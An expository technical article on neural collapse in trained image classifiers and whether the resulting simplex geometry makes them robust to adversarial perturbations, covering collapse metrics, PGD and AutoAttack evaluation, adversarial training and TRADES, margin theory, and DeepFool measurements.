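# Neural collapse and adversarial fragility: what small perturbations do to the simplex geometry of trained classifiers

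## The geometry of a collapsed classifier and how attacks are defined

Neural collapse is a pattern in the last layer of neural networks trained to sort inputs, usually images, into a fixed set of classes. If training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples, the internal vectors it computes for those examples cluster by class, and the cluster centres spread out into the most symmetric arrangement available. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the phenomenon in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and presented it as, among other things, a source of robustness. Adversarial examples, which were discovered earlier in the same kind of network, are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the class the network assigns. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural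 Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that small adversarial perturbations break the symmetric arrangement, even though a classifier whose classes sit as far apart as possible should be hard to fool. Much of the apparent conflict depends on what collapses and what an attack may change, so the definitions come first.

### Features, classifier and the terminal phase

The layers of a deep classifier before the last one form a feature map $h$, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, called the image's feature. The last layer is linear, with a weight vector $w_c$ and a scalar bias $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes. The network assigns $x$ to the class with the largest score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$.

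Training adjusts the feature map and the linear layer together, usually to minimise the cross-entropy loss. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The error, which counts misclassified examples, can reach zero, but the loss stays positive as long as the correct class has a probability below one. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss after the network classifies every training example correctly, and this stage is called the terminal phase of training. Papyan and colleagues mark its start at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet, the largest of their datasets), because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit.

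### The four properties

Write $h_{i,c}$ for the feature of the $i$-th training example of class $c$, $\mu_c$ for the average feature of that class and $\mu_G$ for the average over all classes. The vector $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ is the class mean as measured from the overall average, and "class mean" refers to this centred vector unless stated otherwise. Two matrices describe the spread of the features. The within-class covariance collects the scatter of examples around their own class average, and the between-class covariance collects the scatter of the class means:

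$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathrm{Ave}_c\, m_c m_c^\top .$$

Neural collapse is the joint appearance of four properties as training proceeds.

- NC1, variability collapse: $\Sigma_W \to 0$. Every training example of a class ends up with nearly the same feature.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: the class means approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
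- NC3, self-duality: the weights line up with the class means. If $M$ is the matrix with columns $m_c$, $W$ the matrix with rows $w_c$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ the square root of the sum of squared entries, then $W^\top/\|W\|_F - M/\|M\|_F \to 0$.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the network's decision becomes that of the simplest rule imaginable, $\arg\max_c\,(\langle w_c,h\rangle+b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|_2$.

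The last two are not independent of the others. Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best linear layer for those features satisfies NC3 and NC4. They showed this for the squared loss, and also for the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches when the features stay fixed. The step to NC4 is short. Once the weights are proportional to the class means (and the biases take their optimal values), the network ranks classes by $\langle m_c, h-\mu_G\rangle$. Now expand the squared distance to a class mean:

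$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\langle m_c, h-\mu_G\rangle + \|m_c\|^2 .$$

Both $\|h-\mu_G\|^2$ and, by NC2, $\|m_c\|^2$ are the same for every class, so the class with the largest score is the one with the nearest mean.

### The simplex

The full name of the arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, "simplex" for short. Its standard form is the set of columns of the $C \times C$ matrix

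$$M^\star = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ the vector of ones. Rotating the columns, placing them in a larger space or rescaling them all by one factor gives a simplex again. Each column has length 1, and any two have inner product $\frac{C}{C-1}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{C}\right) = -\frac{1}{C-1}$.

No set of $C$ equally separated directions can be farther apart than those of the simplex. If every pair among $C$ unit vectors has the same cosine $q$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)q$. This cannot be negative, so $q \ge -1/(C-1)$, with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero. This zero-sum condition will matter below for the choice of optimizer.

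With three classes, the columns of $M^\star$ are $(0.816, -0.408, -0.408)$ and its two rearrangements. The inner product of any two is $-\tfrac12$, the cosine of 120 degrees, so the columns are evenly spaced in a plane. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs, the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle is 96.4 degrees. With a hundred classes the angle is 90.6 degrees, so unless there are only a few classes, "maximally separated" columns are just slightly more than perpendicular.

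Distances are perhaps more informative than angles. In the ten-class simplex, two vertices of length 1 are $\sqrt{20/9} \approx 1.49$ apart, and the nearest-mean rule puts the boundary halfway between them. A feature at its class mean therefore has to move about three quarters of that mean's length before its label changes.

### How the properties are measured

Real networks never reach the limit, so researchers measure each property with a metric that shrinks towards zero as the network gets closer. The two groups whose measurements matter most for robustness use slightly different metrics.

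| Property | Papyan and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$ | $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W)$ |
| NC2, lengths | standard deviation of the lengths of the $m_c$, divided by their average | standard deviation of the lengths |
| NC2, angles | average of $\lvert\cos(m_c,m_{c'})+\frac{1}{C-1}\rvert$ over pairs | the same |
| NC3 | squared distance between $W^\top$ and $M$, each matrix scaled to norm 1 | root of the summed squared distances between $w_c$ and $m_c$, each vector scaled to length 1 |
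| NC4 | share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree | share of disagreements on the set under study |

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse. $\Sigma_B$ generally has no ordinary inverse, because $C$ class means that sum to zero span at most $C-1$ dimensions. The pseudo-inverse inverts the matrix within that span and ignores everything outside it. The NC1 measure is a noise-to-signal ratio that compares scatter within classes to scatter between them, using only the directions that separate classes.

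The differences in the table affect the measurements. On ten classes, Su and colleagues report NC1 values ten times those that Papyan and colleagues would compute for the same network. Their length measure also doubles if every feature doubles, even though the shape stays the same. When they examine attacked images, they recompute the class means from those images, grouped by true label unless they say otherwise. But to test a nearest-class-mean classifier under attack, they keep the class means of the clean training images and count how often the nearest mean is the correct one.

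### Where collapse appears and what it depends on

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three architecture families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. The total counts every learning rate they tried, which was ten for each of three networks on ImageNet and 25 for each of three networks on each of the other six datasets. For each of the 21 pairs of dataset and network, they plotted the run with the best final test error. The measures fell during training and kept falling after the terminal phase began.

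This evidence covers a broad range of data and architectures but a narrow range of training recipes. Every run used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and weight decay, equal numbers of examples per class and no data augmentation. The evidence also comes from training images, except for the NC4 measure. Earlier work had reported that collapse does not hold on test images, and Su and colleagues reproduced that result.

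Two studies from 2026 varied how networks were trained. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,900 trainings of small ResNet and VGG networks with six optimizers. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, mattered most, particularly the point at which the optimizer applies it. Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient, adds this pull to the gradient before rescaling ("coupled" weight decay). The closely related AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step ("decoupled"). On one ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, the NC3 measure ended at 0.29 with Adam, 0.35 with SGD and 0.78 with AdamW. Without any weight decay, the collapse measures stayed high for every optimizer over realistic training lengths.

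Zhao and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that simplex vectors sum to zero. If the class means form a simplex and the weights align with them, the weight vectors must also sum to zero, so a network whose weights don't sum to zero cannot have collapsed fully. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, summed over classes, is always zero. Under SGD, therefore, only weight decay acts on the sum of the weights, and it drives that sum to zero exponentially fast. An adaptive optimizer breaks this cancellation. In the extreme case, it keeps only the signs of the gradient. With ten classes already at the simplex, each column of the gradient has one negative entry and nine positive ones, so the signs add up to eight. Decoupled weight decay then leaves the sum of the weights at a positive constant. With coupled decay, the decay term can flip the signs, and the sum goes to zero if the learning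 rate shrinks suitably. The proofs for the sign-based case simplify real training by fixing the features at a simplex and training only the last layer, but the experiments are consistent with them.

A network can also satisfy some of the four properties without the others. In the AdamW run with the lowest NC3 value, the measures for NC1 and NC2 were as low as those of any other optimizer's best run, but NC3 was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for SGD. Zhao and colleagues found that NC4 was satisfied whenever training accuracy came close to 100%, whatever the other measures were, so NC4 alone is weak evidence of collapse. Full collapse also does not seem necessary for accuracy. When they gradually shifted a fixed total of weight decay from the decoupled to the coupled form, collapse improved smoothly and validation accuracy hardly changed.

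Too much weight decay can also prevent collapse. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained small networks first on cross-entropy and then on squared loss, with three random seeds for most settings. On MNIST, a five-layer network collapsed after 290 to 380 passes through the data at three weight-decay strengths between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, but did not collapse for any seed at $5\times10^{-4}$. Wider networks collapsed sooner (257 passes at width 1,024, 383 at width 128). A seven-layer network took longer than a five-layer one (340 passes, compared with 297), but the figures for shallower networks use a looser criterion for collapse, so they cannot show whether depth generally speeds it up or slows it down. Training on cross-entropy alone did not produce collapse in 600 passes, even though the network had fitted every training image by the tenth.

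These results seem to conflict. Rupa counts a network as uncollapsed when its within-class scatter stalls at about 3% of the between-class scatter. The Adam run that came closest to full collapse in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues had an NC1 value of 0.04, at a weight decay a hundred times stronger. The losses differ and the two ratios are only roughly comparable, but part of the disagreement is surely about what threshold counts as collapse, and there is no agreed threshold. Zhao and colleagues make the same point and describe collapse as stronger or weaker relative to a network's starting values. That approach seems sensible for robustness work as well.

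### Perturbations and attacks

Everything so far describes where features lie, but NC1 to NC3 do not limit how far a feature can move when an attacker slightly changes its image.

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an input $x$, bounded in size and chosen to alter the network's prediction. The bound is called the perturbation radius $\epsilon$, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$, may not exceed $\epsilon$, and a common choice is 128/255, or about 0.5. The $\ell_\infty$ radius allows perturbations with a much larger Euclidean length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and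 shifting each of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ radius.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for such a perturbation. It starts from the original image, or from a random point nearby, and repeats one step:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f(x^k),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ the network and $y$ the true label. The attack moves each pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range around the original image. Su and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, so four steps in a constant direction reach the edge and the rest refine the result. The $\ell_2$ version scales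 the gradient to unit length instead of using its signs, and projects onto a ball.

This is the untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack names the wrong class $y_t$ in advance and steps downhill on the loss for that class:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f(x^k),y_t)\big)\Big).$$

Targeted attacks have a practical advantage for studying geometry because they can keep the classes equally populated, as the simplex requires. An experimenter can target class 2 for every image of class 1, class 3 for every image of class 2, and so on.

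### Training against attacks

Standard training uses unperturbed examples only. Adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), replaces each example by the worst version of it that an attack can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathrm{Ave}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big).$$

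The inner maximum has no closed form, so PGD approximates it. Each training update attacks the network with its current parameters $\theta$, then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, which is computed only on the attacked images.

TRADES brings them back in. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the natural error, made on clean inputs, and a boundary error, which comes from inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within reach of a decision boundary. Their training loss has one term for each:

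$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}\big(f(x),f(\bar x)\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on the clean image. $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and $\bar x$ is the perturbed image PGD finds when it tries to maximise that divergence. The constant $\beta$, commonly 6, sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy. The second term does not use the true label. It penalises the network for predicting differently on $x$ and $\bar x$, whether or not its prediction on $x$ was correct, whereas adversarial training teaches the network to predict the correct class on the perturbed image.

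### Testing a claim of robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. A stronger attack can only lower it, so any reported value is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that radius, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. This is a risk deep in the terminal phase of training, when the loss on an image is almost zero and so is its gradient. If the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, PGD has no direction to follow and fails even if the network is not robust.

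The usual safeguard is AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss built from ratios of score differences, which does not shrink when the network's scores grow. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks can greatly lower the measured robust accuracy. If one attack fools the network on images 1 to 50 out of a hundred and another on images 41 to 90, each alone gives 50% robust accuracy and the pair gives 10%. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack scores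 for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

A fixed set of attacks, however, cannot exploit the particular way a new defence works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), therefore asked for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker. Adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the defences they tested, which came from leading conferences and whose inventors had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked against every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A standard attack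 may fail to target a defence that reshapes the features or swaps in a nearest-mean rule, so a good AutoAttack score for such a defence is a reason to design a better attack before trusting the score.

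## What the mathematics guarantees, and against which noise

Papyan and colleagues gave two theoretical reasons to expect a collapsed network to be stable against both random and adversarial noise. Both arguments are mathematically sound, but they concern perturbations of the feature vector. The attacks defined above perturb the image, and the feature map determines how much that changes the feature vector.

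### The best arrangement against Gaussian noise

Theorem 5 of their paper treats classification as a communication problem. A sender picks one of $C$ classes at random and transmits its class mean $\mu_c$, a vector of length at most 1. The channel adds Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the receiver guesses the class from $h = \mu_c + z$ with a linear rule. The length limit is essential, because without it a designer could make errors as rare as desired by moving the means farther apart. The quality of a design is its error exponent,

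$$\beta = -\lim_{\sigma\to 0}\sigma^2 \log P(\text{wrong class}),$$

so for small $\sigma$ the probability of an error is roughly $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$. Halving the noise then turns an error rate of one in a hundred into about one in a hundred million. Papyan and colleagues take the limit of small noise because NC1 removes the scatter within classes late in training.

The theorem gives the largest possible exponent as $\frac{C}{4(C-1)}$, and only the simplex and its rotated or reflected copies attain it.

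The value follows from half the distance between two vertices. When Gaussian noise is small, nearly all errors come from noise vectors close to the shortest one that can cause an error, and the exponent is half the squared length of that shortest vector. For two classes, no rule can do better in the worse case than a boundary halfway between the means. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the closest pair of means, then

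$$\beta \le \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{\Delta^2}{8}.$$

It remains to find the largest possible $\Delta$. Papyan and colleagues use a chain of lemmas, but one identity is enough:

$$\sum_{c<c'}\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2 = C\sum_c\|\mu_c\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_c\mu_c\Big\|^2 \le C^2 .$$

There are $C(C-1)/2$ pairs, so the average squared distance, and therefore the smallest, is at most $\frac{2C}{C-1}$. Equality requires unit lengths, a zero sum and equal distances, which together define the simplex. Substituting $\Delta^2 = \frac{2C}{C-1}$ gives $\beta = \frac{C}{4(C-1)}$. With weights equal to the class means, the boundary between two classes perpendicularly bisects the segment joining their means, so a linear rule reaches the bound.

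The simplex has only a small advantage unless there are very few classes. The best exponent is 0.5 for two classes, 0.278 for ten and 0.253 for a hundred. Perpendicular class means lie $\sqrt2$ apart and have an exponent of 0.25, which is 10% below the optimum for ten classes and 1% below it for a hundred. Most of the protection therefore comes from low scatter around well-separated means rather than from the exact angles between them.

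The theorem is about random noise, but its proof depends only on the distance from a class mean to the nearest boundary. An adversary who could edit the feature vector directly would have to cover the same distance, so the simplex is also the best arrangement against that adversary. But the adversary can cause an error with a much shorter perturbation than random noise typically needs. Suppose ten unit-length class means form a simplex in a 512-dimensional feature space, and the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.1$. The noise vector is about 2.3 long, three times the distance to the boundary, but the chance of an error is below one in a trillion because almost none of the noise points towards any particular boundary. An adversary who picks the direction needs a perturbation of length 0.745.

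### Equal singular values

The other argument concerns the last layer as a matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. Papyan and colleagues start from the classical problem of recovering $x$ from $y = Mx$, where very unequal singular values make the error in $x$ depend heavily on the direction of the error in $y$. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, an error of 0.01 in $y$ becomes an error of 0.001 in $x$ along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, no direction amplifies errors more than another.

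The simplex has this property. Its standard matrix satisfies

$$M^{\star\top}M^\star = \frac{C}{C-1}\left(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right),$$

whose eigenvalues are $\frac{C}{C-1}$, repeated $C-1$ times, and a single zero. Every nonzero singular value of $M^\star$ is therefore $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$, or 1.05 for ten classes. By NC3 the weight matrix is a multiple of the transposed class means. The last layer then stretches every disturbance within the span of the class means by the same factor and ignores anything outside that span.

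Papyan and colleagues compare this with earlier defences that imposed similar conditions during training. "Parseval Networks", which introduced one of these defences, reported better robustness to adversarial examples after forcing the linear and convolutional layers to be approximate tight frames, matrices with nearly equal singular values. Constraining all those layers limits amplification along most of the path from the image to the scores, whereas collapse constrains only the last matrix. If the earlier layers turn an image change of length 0.01 into a feature change of length 1, a perfectly conditioned last layer still passes that change on to the scores.

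Papyan and colleagues accordingly limit their theoretical claim to an implicit form of stability "in the last-layer". They still expected the whole network to become more robust as it approached the simplex, and tested this with the DeepFool attack.

### Margins in the terminal phase

Later theory explains why training beyond zero error should separate the classes so well. The central quantity is the margin of a training example: the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, bounded the smallest margin over a training set with $n$ examples per class. If the matrix $H$ holds all the training features, then

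$$\text{smallest margin} \le \frac{\|W\|_F^2+\|H\|_F^2}{2(C-1)\sqrt n},$$

with equality exactly when the features and weights have collapsed and $\|W\|_F = \|H\|_F$. For a given total size of weights and features, collapse is the arrangement with the largest margin.

They also studied how training gets there, using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the cross-entropy loss without weight decay. Once the total loss falls below $\log 2$, every example is classified correctly. The weights and features then grow without limit, but their direction tends towards stationary points of the problem of separating all examples by a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible norms. Some of these stationary points are not collapsed, but a further theorem shows that those are saddle points, with a direction in which the loss still decreases. In *A Geometric Analysis of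 Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion for cross-entropy with weight decay, where simplexes are the only global minimisers and every other critical point is a saddle.

Ji and colleagues remark that max-margin directions are usually robust, but they do not prove this for perturbed inputs. In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) show that the smallest margin tends to infinity as the training loss tends to zero, and they derive a bound on test error that tightens as margins grow. They use these results to explain the gains in test accuracy during the terminal phase.

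These margins are not normalised, which weakens the argument. Doubling all weights and features quadruples every margin without moving any decision boundary. The bound also assumes a fixed upper limit on the margins of all the networks considered, which is hard to reconcile with margins that grow indefinitely. It covers only errors on new, unperturbed images, and even on those, collapse does not determine accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained networks that converged to simplexes with different rotations or different assignments of classes to vertices. All fitted the training set perfectly with almost no remaining loss, yet their test accuracies differed widely.

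The margin in feature space differs from the margin in input space. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) define the input margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. They note that the score margin is proportional to the feature's distance from the decision boundary when the weight vectors are all equally far apart, as they are in a collapsed network. To compare the score margin with the input margin, they ran the FAB attack on 10,000 test images for each of several robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. The two margins ranked the images similarly in most networks, with rank correlations of up to 0.86, but the relation was weaker in two CIFAR-10 networks. They add that input margins may not be meaningful for networks with no robust accuracy, since every image lies close to a boundary. The score margin can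 therefore be a good guide to which images are vulnerable, but the evidence comes from networks already trained to resist attacks.

### Why the standard model leaves out perturbed inputs

Ji, Zhu, Gao and their colleagues all prove their results on margin growth or optimal geometry in the unconstrained features model, a simplified setting that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The model replaces the feature map with one vector for each training image, which the optimiser can move freely, together with the weights of the last layer. The usual justification is that modern networks have so many parameters that they can place their training features almost anywhere.

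This simplification is reasonable for explaining collapse, because NC1 to NC3 describe only the weights and the features of training images. But the model can't address robustness. A perturbed image $x+\delta$ is not a training image, so the table has no entry for it and $h(x+\delta)$ is undefined. A theorem proved in the model is therefore compatible both with a network that keeps $h(x+\delta)$ next to $h(x)$ and with one that sends it to the mean of another class. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge that such feature maps have "no hope of generalizing to a test set", so they make the benefits of collapse for test images conditional on the feature map generalising.

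### How much input sensitivity an attack needs

The missing quantity is input sensitivity, the distance a feature moves per unit of change in the input. A short calculation shows how little of it an attacker needs. Take ten classes with class means of length 1, and an image whose feature lies exactly at its class mean, 0.745 from the nearest boundary and 1.49 from the other vertices. The usual $\ell_\infty$ radius on CIFAR-10 allows a perturbation of Euclidean length up to 1.74, so the average sensitivities needed along the path are

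$$\frac{0.745}{1.74}\approx 0.43 \quad\text{(to the boundary)},\qquad \frac{1.49}{1.74}\approx 0.86\quad\text{(to another class mean)}.$$

Under the smaller $\ell_2$ radius of 128/255, the corresponding figures are about 1.5 and 3.0.

A feature map that halves distances can thus still be vulnerable at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius if some allowed perturbation moves the feature straight towards another class mean. An average sensitivity below 0.43 along every path the attacker could take would rule this out, but none of the four collapse properties implies that bound.

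The unit here is the length of a class mean, so in a real network one would first divide the features by that length. The starting point also overstates the network's robustness, because test features scatter more widely than training features and many start closer to a boundary.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured a related quantity in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They searched the allowed $\ell_\infty$ region around each test image for the largest change in the network's outputs per unit of input change, and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10 the average was 425.7 after standard training, 26.2 after adversarial training and 13.1 after TRADES with $\beta=6$. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0%, 43.5% and 48.6% respectively. All three networks classified at least 98.9% of the clean training images correctly. The averages depend on the scale of the outputs, which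 can vary between networks, so they cannot be used directly in the calculation above. Yang and colleagues also did not measure collapse. Still, a sixteenfold difference between standard and adversarial training is large for two networks that fit the training images almost equally well.

### Two feature maps that collapse equally

A toy example proves that collapse alone does not determine robustness. The inputs are single numbers, and the training set consists of $-1$, from class A, and $+1$, from class B. Consider the family of feature maps

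$$h_t(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & x < t\\ +1 & x \ge t\end{cases}$$

with a switch at some point $t$ between the two inputs. For every such $t$, the training features are $-1$ and $+1$. There is no scatter within a class. The class means have equal length and cosine $-1$, which is the two-class simplex. With weights of $-1$ and $+1$ the last layer matches the class means, and its decision is the nearest mean. Every measure of collapse is perfect, whatever the value of $t$.

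With $t = 0$, each training input is 1 away from the switch, the best possible result for two points that are 2 apart. With $t = 0.99$, the input $-1$ has a margin of 1.99, but the input $+1$ has a margin of 0.01. The smallest margin in input space is a hundred times smaller, yet the collapse measures are identical for both networks. Moving $t$ closer to 1 makes the smallest margin arbitrarily small. Robustness therefore depends on which of these maps the training procedure selects.

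Real networks compute continuous functions, but continuity changes little. A ramp that rises from $-1$ at $x=0.98$ to $+1$ at $x=1$ also crosses zero at $x=0.99$ and gives the same two training features.

Robustness depends on the total movement of the feature between an example and the edge of the perturbation radius, which is why the calculation above uses an average along the path. A steep slope far from every example does no harm. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) uses a similar pair of points to show that a classifier with a step halfway between them is as robust as possible, even though its slope at the step is infinite.

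### Robust collapse is possible in principle

If two differently labelled images were almost identical, any feature map that sent them to different vertices would be fragile near them. Yang and colleagues used exact nearest-neighbour search to check for such pairs. The table gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distances they found between differently labelled images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes.

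| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack radius | Training distance divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

In every row, the distance is more than twice the radius, so the regions an attacker can reach from two differently labelled images never overlap. In CIFAR-10, for example, any two differently labelled training images differ by at least 54 steps, on the 0 to 255 scale, in at least one colour value, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. The training distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicated images with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

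Yang and colleagues proved that such separation guarantees a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They score each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, and choose the class with the smallest score. A small adaptation turns this into a feature map that collapses. Let $r$ be half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images (0.106 for CIFAR-10), let $d_c(x)$ be the $\ell_\infty$ distance from $x$ to the nearest training image of class $c$, and let the $m_c$ be the vertices of a simplex. Define

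$$h(x) = \sum_c \max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{d_c(x)}{r}\right) m_c .$$

For a training image of class $y$, $d_y = 0$ and every other $d_c$ is at least $2r$, so $h(x) = m_y$ and collapse is exact. If the image is perturbed by $s < r$, its distance to class $y$ is at most $s$ and its distance to every other class is still more than $r$, so only the class-$y$ term of the sum is nonzero. The feature becomes a positive multiple of $m_y$, at least $1-s/r$ times its original length, and $m_y$ remains the nearest class mean. At the usual radius of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 feature keeps at least 70% of its length. Perfect collapse and perfect robustness on the training images are therefore compatible, even at more than three times that radius.

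The construction is useless as a practical classifier because any new image more than 0.106 from every training image gets the feature zero, which is equally close to all class means. Based on the distances between test and training images, Yang and colleagues argue that robust and accurate classifiers should exist for these test sets too, but they acknowledge that a finite sample cannot show that the underlying distributions are separated.

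Even when such a map exists, a network may be unable to learn it from the available data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a family of problems in which this happens. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the inputs have 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an arbitrary rule $\phi$ assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate equals the label times a tiny number.

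A learner can reach 100% test accuracy by reading the sign of the last coordinate. A robust classifier also exists. It applies $\phi$ to the signs of the first 22 coordinates, which no perturbation shorter than 1 can flip. But no learner can infer $\phi$ from this sample, because the training set covers at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million sign combinations and its labels carry no information about the rest. When an attacker sets the last coordinate to zero, a learner must guess on nearly every input, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all rules $\phi$, is below 51%.

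Here too, perfect collapse is compatible with both solutions. A feature map can achieve it by outputting the sign of the last coordinate or by applying $\phi$. Both maps also collapse on test data, so the failure of real networks to collapse on test images cannot fully explain their fragility.

The problem is artificial, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of it in real images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust performance rose reliably with the amount of training data. Ordinary classifiers also still achieved high accuracy on images projected onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation in the data. A small perturbation can erase the information in such directions, so a robust classifier cannot rely on it, whereas standard training can use it to form class clusters.

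## Measurements of robustness while collapse develops

Papyan and colleagues predicted that robustness would grow with collapse. To test this, they measured at successive points in training how large a perturbation an attack needed to change the predicted label of a test image. The required perturbation grew during the terminal phase, and this result is the main empirical source of the claim that collapse brings robustness.

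### The DeepFool measurements

PGD looks for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed radius. DeepFool, the attack in this experiment, instead looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class $k$. DeepFool replaces each $g_k$ by its tangent at the current image, which puts the boundary with class $k$ at an estimated distance of

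$$\frac{|g_k(x)|}{\|\nabla g_k(x)\|_2}.$$

The attack steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats from there until the label changes. The total displacement is $r(x)$. If the scores are linear functions of the image, $r(x)$ is the shortest perturbation that changes the label. For a deep network, the length of $r(x)$ is an upper bound on the length of the shortest such perturbation, because a shorter one may exist in a direction the attack did not try.

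For each of their 21 pairs of dataset and network, Papyan and colleagues averaged $\|r(x)\|_2/\|x\|_2$, the length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image, over 100 test images. From the first epoch (pass through the training data) with zero training error to the last epoch, this average rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the pairs. Most of the improvement during training came in this terminal phase.

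The mean gain is almost ten times the median, so a minority of the 21 pairs must account for nearly all of the total of 5.15. Eleven pairs gained at most 0.0252 each, or 0.28 together, so the other ten gained at least 0.49 on average, about half the length of the image itself.

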